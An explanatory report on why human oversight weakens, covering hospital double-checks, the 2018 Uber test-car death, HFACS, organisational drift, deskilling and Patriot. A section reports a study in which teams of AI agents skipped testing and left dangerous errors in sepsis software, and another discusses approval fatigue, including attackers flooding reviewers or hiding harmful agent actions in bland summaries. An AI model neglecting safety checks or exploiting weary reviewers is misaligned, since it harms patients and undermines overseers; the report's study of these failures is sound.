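It is hard to keep a second check independent on a busy ward. Observers watched 3,563 medicine administrations that required a double check and recorded an independent one in only 36. In 3,296, one nurse had shared information that could influence the other. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of research on hospital practice, lists interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. It also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent.

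This partly explains why evidence from hospitals is inconclusive. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates double-checking with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence of lower error rates. Most of the comparisons in that review had not established whether the checks were independent. When a hospital finds no benefit, the second person may have signed without checking independently.

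### Teams of AI agents

AI agents working in teams can also leave problems to one another. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models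 and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Teams tested the finished software on real data less often, so they found fewer of its dangerous errors. When they did find one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the program, and nobody took responsibility for the whole.

The researchers tried several remedies. The next table shows how much each one raised the share of sepsis cases caught, on average, compared with the ordinary team. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after adjusting statistically for whether the agents tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

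| Arrangement | Improvement | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| A team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| A team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| A team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| A team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. Most of the benefit of having a safety lead disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the role worked by getting the team to test the software and fix the problems they found. The specification seems instead to have made each agent more cautious. The improvement from the group chat was not statistically significant.

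Reviews by a dedicated reviewer, another programmer or the project manager did not reliably catch safety problems, even when the reviewers were told to look for them. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. Adding a checker therefore helped less than giving one agent a clear duty and the authority to carry it out.

These results call for some caution. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, missing checks explained the gaps less clearly, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Another Claude model, which knew each run's outcome in advance, judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, discovered and fixed problems, though it had to support its judgements with quotations. The agents also had different parts of a job, whereas the students in Berlin shared the same one. The agents'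 behaviour looks more like confusion about who was responsible for a problem than laziness.

### When the checker is a supervisor

Nearly all the human experiments used people of equal rank who worked together for a couple of hours at most. A supervisor, by contrast, has power over the operator, may have known them for years and usually sees their decision before checking it.

In Cymek's 2024 experiment, first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work, searched longer than second inspectors, and possibly longer than people working alone. Second inspectors saw a reliable colleague's answer, and nobody reviewed their checking. If operators behave like first inspectors and supervisors like second inspectors, supervision might make the operator more careful and the supervisor less so. This extrapolates from students looking for letters, but it fits the finding that people keep up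 their effort when they expect someone to assess it.

Rank could also change how willing people are to disagree. Cymek cites interviews in which health workers said that people double-checking a dose tend to defer to authority. An operator may therefore check a supervisor's decisions poorly, even if the supervisor checks the operator's well. In an earlier experiment, telling some second inspectors of copper parts that their partner was highly experienced made no difference to how many flaws they found. But the partner had missed a third of the flaws, so the inspectors could see that the reputation was undeserved.

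In another experiment that Cymek describes, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. Years of good work by an operator might have a stronger effect on a supervisor, because they provide much more evidence of reliability. Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers in the robot study, told Gizmodo, in *Humans Are More Likely to Slack Off When Working With Robots*, that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Cymek told Robohub, in *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, that measuring the problem's size will require tests with skilled workers in their real workplaces.

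Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) says supervisors may make errors 10% of the time or more when checking someone else's work, but it cites no study, so the figure is only a rough guide. If an operator missed 20% of failures and a supervisor independently missed 10%, together they would miss only 2%. But a supervisor who relies on the operator's account, or on the same faulty sensor, will miss many of the same failures. And there is no second check if one person takes on both, as the track manager did before the Grayrigg derailment.

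To measure how often their supervisors catch errors, organisations could add known errors to the records that supervisors review. Airports already do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Organisations could also compare the planted errors that operators and supervisors each miss, to learn whether both tend to miss the same ones.

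## How did supervision fail in the 2018 Uber test-vehicle death?

In the autumn of 2017, Uber stopped putting a second person in the self-driving cars it was testing in Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, and its only operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor records, video of the operator and the company's own files. The files show what the people above the operator knew and what they could have found out.

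### The car

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, which did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. The operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then tried to classify her and predict where she would go:

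| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, and not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
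| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, and partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's trainers used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare operators for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

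The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for the next second. Engineers had added this delay, called *action suppression*, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert told her that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

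Uber disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 simulations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. With that system off, Uber was relying mainly on the operator to prevent a collision.

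### The operator

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of the trip, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car to travel a third of a mile at the 45 mph speed limit. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance lasted from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to avoid her.

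The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said those successful trips explained why anyone would take such a risk, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency explains only part of her behaviour. In the experiments on it, people check a reliable system less when other tasks compete for their attention, but this operator brought the competing task with her, against company rules. The investigators described her longest glance as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". The car's good record probably made watching a show feel safe, but other operators had driven the same reliable cars, and nobody knows how many of them did the same.

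### The supervisors

Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Every car had a camera facing the operator, so supervisors could see what operators did instead of relying on their accounts. But the supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the video. With eight-hour shifts, a supervisor who spent an hour a day watching it at four times normal speed would have seen only about 3% of their operators' work.

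Uber said that site managers made random spot checks, which leaves unclear who was responsible for them. The company recorded a check only when it revealed an infraction, so it could not say how often checks took place. It acknowledged that they were infrequent and usually followed a report of a rule violation.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. It had kept no record of the checks that found no violations, so it could not tell how common the problem was. Eighteen violations in 20 checks would suggest that phone use was constant, while 18 in 2,000 would suggest that it was rare.

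Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Her colleagues had never reported her, she had no disciplinary record, and in the last quarter of 2017 she received a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A supervisor could judge those qualities without watching her in the car. In Leveson's terms, the supervisor's process model of this operator was based on feedback that had little to do with whether she was watching the road.

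### The managers

When the operator began her training, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who now noted events on a tablet. The company told the NTSB that the tablet had made the task simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more cars.

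The NTSB objected that the remaining operator had more to do and occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Operators had also lost a colleague who might notice a hazard or remind them to pay attention. The experiments on shared monitoring give some reason to doubt that a second person would have doubled the attention paid to the road, but someone in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

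Removing the second operator probably also weakened supervision. Most spot checks followed a report, and Uber encouraged operators to report one another. An operator driving alone had no colleague in the car to report her, so supervisors had less reason to look at her video. Uber therefore needed more systematic checks after the change, but investigators found no evidence that it added any.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also acted as safety manager, so the same person had to run the tests and judge whether they were safe.

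Managers could learn almost nothing about operators' attention from the company's trip and incident counts, because an operator's lapse went uncounted if the car coped by itself. The figures would still have reassured most managers. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the 37 other crashes and incidents the company had recorded in self-driving mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test car. Landsberg thought that managers had become complacent too, and had dropped the second person partly because the tests were going so well.

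Arizona did not make up for the company's weaknesses. It required no application or safety plan from companies that tested cars with a person inside.

### Sorting the failures with HFACS

Rasmussen's hierarchy has no separate level for supervisors, but the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) does. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, two American researchers, developed it from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. As they explain in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Human Factors Checklist Provides Tool for Accident/Incident Investigation* (2001), they wanted to make the Swiss cheese model usable by specifying what the holes are. HFACS has four levels: the unsafe acts of operators, the conditions that made those acts more likely, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. It divides unsafe supervision into four kinds:

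- **Inadequate supervision:** the supervisor fails to provide guidance, training or oversight, or to keep track of performance.
- **Planned inappropriate operations:** the supervisor plans the work in a way that exposes people to unacceptable risk, for example by pairing two inexperienced pilots or leaving a crew too little time to rest.
- **Failure to correct a known problem:** the supervisor knows about a deficiency in a person, their training or their equipment and lets it continue.
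- **Supervisory violations:** the supervisor wilfully disregards a rule, for example by letting an unqualified pilot fly.

The investigators did not use HFACS in their report on Tempe, but their evidence can be sorted into its categories:

| Evidence | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors rarely reviewed video, and apparently never this operator's | Inadequate supervision | Well |
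| One operator did the work of two | Planned inappropriate operations | Partly, because the decision came from above the supervisors |
| Uber knew of 18 phone violations but did not introduce regular checks | Failure to correct a known problem | Partly, because nobody is known to have been aware of this operator's phone use |
| A supervisor did not ask the operator to take the drug test that company policy required after a crash | Supervisory violations | Poorly, because it could not have caused the crash and may have been an oversight |
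| The head of operations was also the safety manager | None, as this is an organisational influence | Does not belong under supervision |

The third row matters most for judging the supervisors. If the "known problem" is this operator's phone use, they did not know about it, and their only failure was not checking. If it is phone use among operators in general, the company had known for months and had fired or retrained every operator it caught. But it treated each violation as one operator's fault, when 18 violations were also evidence that the rule alone was not enough.

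Uber may also have committed a supervisory violation before the crash. Its disciplinary rules made using a phone while operating a vehicle a firing offence, yet nine of the 18 operators kept their jobs. But some may have done something less serious, such as using a phone in a parked car.

HFACS also distinguishes *routine* violations, which are habitual and which people in authority tolerate, from *exceptional* ones, which are isolated. When investigators find a routine violation, they are supposed to look higher in the chain of command for whoever failed to enforce the rule. The operator's phone use was habitual within the trip, but the analysis of her gaze covered only that trip. Uber's lack of checks makes it difficult to establish whether she had done the same for months.

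Some of these difficulties come from HFACS itself. The Flight Safety Foundation's reprint lists "failed to identify an at-risk pilot" as an example of failing to correct a known problem, but a supervisor can't know about a problem they haven't identified. Failing to enforce a rule counts as a supervisory violation, but letting someone keep breaking it also looks like failing to correct a known problem. In a later military version, the Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DOD HFACS) Version 7.0*, investigators ask only three main questions about supervision: whether a supervisor broke a rule, whether supervision failed to plan for or assess known hazards, and whether it was inadequate. The 18 violations fit more easily there, as a known hazard that Uber had not planned for.

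### How often do investigators blame supervision?

Supervision rarely appears in the largest HFACS counts. Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2005), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, classified the causes of 1,020 US airline and commuter accidents from 1990 to 2002, all of which involved an error by the crew or a supervisor:

| Category | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate supervision | 36 | 3.5% |
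| Planned inappropriate operations | 8 | 0.8% |
| Failure to correct a known problem | 0 | 0% |
| Supervisory violations | 2 | 0.2% |
| *For comparison:* crew's errors of basic skill | 576 | 56.5% |

The six pilots who classified the causes had instructions to consider only those that the NTSB had named. If the original investigator never asked about the supervisor, the supervisor could not appear in the table. Supervisors may cause few accidents, or investigators may have overlooked them. The pilots agreed more than 85% of the time, which shows that they sorted the named causes consistently, but not whether the NTSB had missed any.

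Shappell and colleagues raised this problem themselves. They cited an HFACS study of 48 accidents in India that found unsafe supervision in 25% of them, and suggested reviewing how American investigators learn to look for it. The higher figure may also reflect worse supervision in India, and fewer than half of those accidents involved similar kinds of flying. A higher figure is not necessarily more accurate either, since an analyst whose checklist includes supervision may feel obliged to find a problem with it.

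The zero for known problems is particularly suspicious because an investigator has to show what a supervisor knew to use that category, and a supervisor who ignored a problem is unlikely to have written it down. Tempe was unusually easy to investigate because the cameras showed what supervisors could have seen, and the company's records showed that it had caught other operators. A supervisor's neglect at a small airline in 1990 would have left much less evidence.

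### Probable cause or contributing factor?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency. They also included Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. The NTSB does not assign blame, but a reader could easily assume that the "probable cause" identifies who was at fault, and prosecutors later charged the operator, not the company.

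The operator's inattention was arguably the main cause of the death. She was trained and rested, the street lighting was adequate, and nothing blocked her view. Watching the road was her main task, and if she had done it, the pedestrian would probably have lived. Supervisors might have missed her inattention even if they had reviewed more video.

Uber had designed its tests on the assumption that 254 people would stay attentive through long, uneventful drives. It had already caught 18 of them with phones. In his concurring statement, Landsberg wrote that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". On this view, the company's decisions made a crash of this kind likely sooner or later, even though the operator's inattention explains why this car hit this woman.

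The Department of Defense's guide helps clarify the disagreement, though it covers military accidents and does not bind the NTSB. Under its test, a factor is causal if correcting it would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. It is contributory if it helped the events progress without directly producing the harm. A factor that meets both descriptions counts as causal.

The operator's inattention passes this test, but so do some decisions at other levels. Volvo's simulations suggest that its emergency braking would have prevented the collision or made it much less severe. A second person in the car would probably have objected to the phone or seen the woman. It is less clear that video review passes, because it would have helped only if the operator had used her phone on earlier trips and a supervisor had happened to check one of them.

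The guide adds that a factor is merely contributory if it was a highly probable result of something else. If leaving one person alone with reliable automation makes inattention highly probable, then the operator's inattention was contributory and the company's decisions were the causes. The NTSB leaned that way when it called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. But an effect can be typical without being likely in any particular person. Settling the point would require knowing how many other operators also looked at their phones, which regular spot checks would have revealed.

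The order of the causes matters less for preventing another crash than it seems. The NTSB made six recommendations, to the federal car safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials and Uber. It addressed none to operators, and aimed all six at levels of oversight that it had described as contributing to the crash or had criticised for lax rules.

### What Uber changed

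Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

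Each car again carried two operators, one to watch the road and the other to record events and act as a second monitor. Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to the supervisor, who reviews the video and decides what to do. Supervisors therefore no longer have to wait for a complaint before reviewing video.

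The Tempe timeline roughly shows how much this might have helped. By the NTSB's figures, the operator had to be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time. Her last glance away from the road began 6 seconds before impact, so a chime after 3 seconds would have left her about one second to look up, see the woman and brake. That would have been too little time for a supervisor to intervene. But the operator's 26.5-second glance came about 23 minutes before the crash. A supervisor who received a report of it and watched the video immediately could have called her and ended the trip.

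That depends on supervisors reading the reports promptly, and Uber told investigators that it used the system for coaching, which can wait until after a shift. Supervisors could also receive too many reports. In the last three minutes before the crash, seven of the operator's glances lasted at least 3 seconds. If each had triggered a report, one car would have sent seven, and a supervisor with 16 operators might begin to ignore them, as controllers can begin to ignore conflict alerts that sound too often.

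Uber also made the rules harder to overlook by requiring operators to acknowledge the phone and disciplinary policies individually. Previously, both had been part of a longer booklet that nobody had to sign. Operators could now spend no more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. Any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

The company also created a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager, and moved operator training and operational safety into it from the operations department. The NTSB thought that organisational changes like these might bring the greatest long-term benefit, though Uber did not expect its full safety management system to be in place until 2024. If someone again proposed removing the second operator to run more cars, people who were not responsible for running the tests could now object.

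## Why does oversight weaken over months and years?

Uber deliberately took the second person out of its test cars, but oversight often weakens without anyone deciding to weaken it. Safety researchers call this *drift*: everyday practice gradually moves away from the conditions under which people judged the system safe. Habits change, operators lose skills they no longer use and get used to approving requests, and the machine may change faster than the training and procedures for it.

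### Pressure towards the boundary

Rasmussen pictured work as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, the most work people will accept, and the limit of acceptable performance. Crossing the last one can cause an accident. Within these boundaries, people have some freedom in how they do the job, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of gas molecules.

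Two pressures direct these movements towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Managers want more output for less money, which moves work away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Safety campaigns can counter these pressures, but Rasmussen warned that they work only while they continue.

People may not notice how close they are to an accident, because hazardous systems usually have several defences and nothing visible happens when one of them lapses. Suppose a plant faces 1,000 dangerous situations a year and has three independent defences, each of which fails once in 100 times. All three fail together once in a million times, so the plant can expect one accident every 1,000 years. If staff stop using one defence, it can expect one every 10 years. But it still has a 61% chance of getting through the next five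 years without an accident, compared with 99.5% if staff had kept all three. Five years without an accident are weak evidence that the defence was unnecessary, although they will probably seem like strong evidence to the people who dropped it. If another department then drops a second defence for the same reason, the plant can expect ten accidents a year.

Rasmussen based his account partly on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry. He concluded that organisations had migrated towards these accidents under pressure to cut costs, and that if the specific trigger had been prevented, something else would probably have set off the accident. But these cases all ended in disaster, so they can't show how many organisations under the same pressure stay safe.

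### Deviance and practical drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in a 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed and let hot gas escape. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, analysed it and formally accepted the risk. Each safe return made the next case of damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this *normalisation of deviance*. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the organisation keeps changing what it regards as normal.

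Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, studied a 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Under the written plan, no aircraft was to enter the area before fighters had checked it. Helicopter crews routinely entered earlier, but the fighter pilots still expected to find no friendly aircraft there. In what Snook called *practical drift*, each group adapts the plan to suit its own work while assuming that the others still follow it. This does little harm until the groups suddenly have to coordinate closely.

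A manager who follows Rasmussen would look for cost pressure and shrinking margins. One who follows Vaughan would read the list of exceptions that the organisation has formally approved, and one who follows Snook would ask each group what it thinks the others do. The Washington tower's rule on combining positions softened from "must" to "should" over eight years. This looks more like Vaughan's kind of drift because the change was made in writing.

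Drift is much harder to recognise before an accident than afterwards, when investigators know which departures from plan ended badly. Every workplace departs from its plans, and many departures are harmless or even make the work safer. Rasmussen's solution was to identify the boundary in advance and make it visible to the people working near it. A tower could, for example, set the number of aircraft at which a supervisor must separate combined positions. Without such a limit, a manager has little basis for distinguishing drift from sensible adaptation. Rasmussen preferred a visible boundary to a wider safety margin because people tend to use up the extra margin, as some drivers do when their cars have anti-lock brakes.

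### Loss of skill

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over requires practised skill, but the automation has removed most of the practice. It may require more skill than the old manual job did, because something unusual has probably happened.

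*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a guide for US Army air defence, relays two further points from Bainbridge. An automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until there is too little time to act. The first generation of automated systems may also have been "riding on the skills" of people who used to do the work by hand, skills that later operators could not be expected to have.

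Bainbridge's argument also implies that supervisors will eventually lack manual experience. If a plant automates its reactors this year, promotes operators after ten years and employs them as supervisors for another fifteen, every new supervisor in the first ten years will have done at least some manual work, but none promoted later will have. By year 25, the last supervisor with manual experience will have retired. The effect may be hard to see in the early years, because experienced supervisors can still catch what newer operators miss. Later, operators and supervisors will lack the same knowledge and are likely to miss the same failures. Supervisors who have never run a reactor by hand will also find it harder to judge when an operator should take manual control.

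Supervisors may need this experience even more than operators do. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts can follow a situation with less continuous attention and recover their understanding faster after an interruption. A supervisor who checks on six operators in turn needs both abilities all day. However, the effect on supervisors is inferred from how promotion works, and the best recent evidence comes from people who do the work themselves.

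Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

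| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained so after adjusting for age and sex. The fall in the number of adenomas per colonoscopy was not significant, and the doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate as before.

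The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so it would be surprising if they had lost much skill in three months. They may instead have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had come to expect its help. The comparison was also not randomised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, wider trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. It found no direct evidence of deskilling in any other study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

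A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
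| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results after its removal differed significantly from those at the start.

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, is below that range. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a decline that steep, but it does not rule out a smaller one. Differences between the trials could also matter. Doctors may be less likely to overlook larger polyps even when they search carelessly, and three of the less experienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The Norwegians also stopped using AI completely, while the Polish doctors had it on some days and not on others. The Polish arrangement is closer to a workplace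 where the AI occasionally fails, which is when the operator's own skill matters most.

### Approval fatigue

Oversight can also weaken because operators stop using skills they still have. AI agents often pause to ask for permission before they act, and a person who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. This is called *approval fatigue*, a term that covers both tiredness, which a break can cure, and habit, which can persist after rest and matters more over months and years.

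In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. Agents produce plans, actions and results faster than people can review them, so people take shortcuts. For example, programmers may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. As people do less of the work themselves, they understand it less and become worse at judging it.

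Training could then make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval to evaluate agents and train later versions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies and personal accounts of people taking shortcuts, but they present the training loop only as a possibility. Their evidence for lasting mental decline comes partly from research in other settings, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This research falls far short of showing that someone who approves agents' actions for a year becomes worse at it.

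If people do tire, asking them to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need human approval. The selective guard asks a person five times, and the cautious guard asks hundreds of times. In a made-up example, the selective guard passes on 70% of dangerous actions and a fresh reviewer catches 95% of those, so about 67% of all dangerous actions are stopped. The cautious guard passes on 99%, but its tired reviewer catches only 30% of those, so about 30% are stopped. The cautious guard would be better only if its reviewer caught more than about 67% of the dangerous actions passed on. Which guard is safer in practice depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

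The strongest evidence that oversight does not simply decline over time comes from users of AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic found experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often, but also interrupted them more often. If their attention had merely faded, they should have interrupted less. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which is arguably a better use of limited attention.

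But a count of interruptions doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many dangerous actions they missed. People who trusted agents too little or found them tiresome may also have stopped using them before they counted as experienced. Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it by flooding reviewers with requests or disguising harmful actions in harmless-looking summaries.

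Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but Anthropic's finding suggests that people are adapting to some extent. The broad claim that oversight damages the overseer therefore goes further than the evidence. The narrower claim that people stop reading requests when they get too many has much stronger support.

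### When the machine changes

Oversight can weaken even if everyone remains as skilled and attentive as before. A software update can suddenly change how a machine behaves. In *model drift*, an AI model becomes less accurate because the world has changed since its training. For example, an air traffic forecast based on last year's flight schedules may get worse when airlines change their schedules. In both cases, supervisors can keep using procedures and process models that no longer fit the machine.

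Oversight of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, weakened over about two decades. Patriot entered service in the 1980s. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

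Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to confuse different kinds of targets, and the Army originally advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for an operator to direct each step, so crews switched to it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down. The Army came to trust the automatic mode and afterwards reduced its crews' training and experience.

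*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how upgrades changed the operator's job "by degrees" from manual control to supervisory control. Training, procedures and staffing did not keep up. Crews practised fixed drills and seemed ready for combat because they performed the drills well. Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified targets, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the control stations that fired the missiles and in the battalion centre above them.

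During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot system had classified both aircraft as missiles, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to fire.

The second of these accidents involved a mistaken order from an officer above the operators. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion centre, ordered the units below to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But those units were in automatic mode, so Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was available,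 and the missile hit the F/A-18. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. In semi-automatic mode the same order would have been a sensible precaution, because an operator would still have had to authorise the shot.

Patriot's evaluators had fallen behind too. MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, still assessed Patriot much like a manually controlled system, emphasising displays and controls. When tests revealed human performance problems, people often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most remained unfixed.

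This case also bears on whether anyone can recognise drift before an accident. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a specialist from the Army's later inquiry told him that it had "predicted everything". Hawley claims less, writing that specialists in human performance are good at predicting what kinds of error will happen but poor at predicting when or how many. A manager who receives such a warning therefore has to decide whether to spend money on it without knowing when, or whether, an accident will happen.

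Hawley had taken a side in the dispute he was judging, but the Army's inquiry also criticised the reliance on drills, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended more human control and more realistic training. The 18% accident rate needs more caution because it comes from only 11 engagements and leaves out every friendly aircraft that Patriot crews tracked and correctly left alone.

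The Army was also slow to close the gap. In 2006, crews preparing to test new Patriot software completed their training without reaching the required performance, and errors like those of 2003 recurred in the test. By 2017 the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught crews to question its classifications. But it had not lengthened training much, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient.

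### Signs that managers can track

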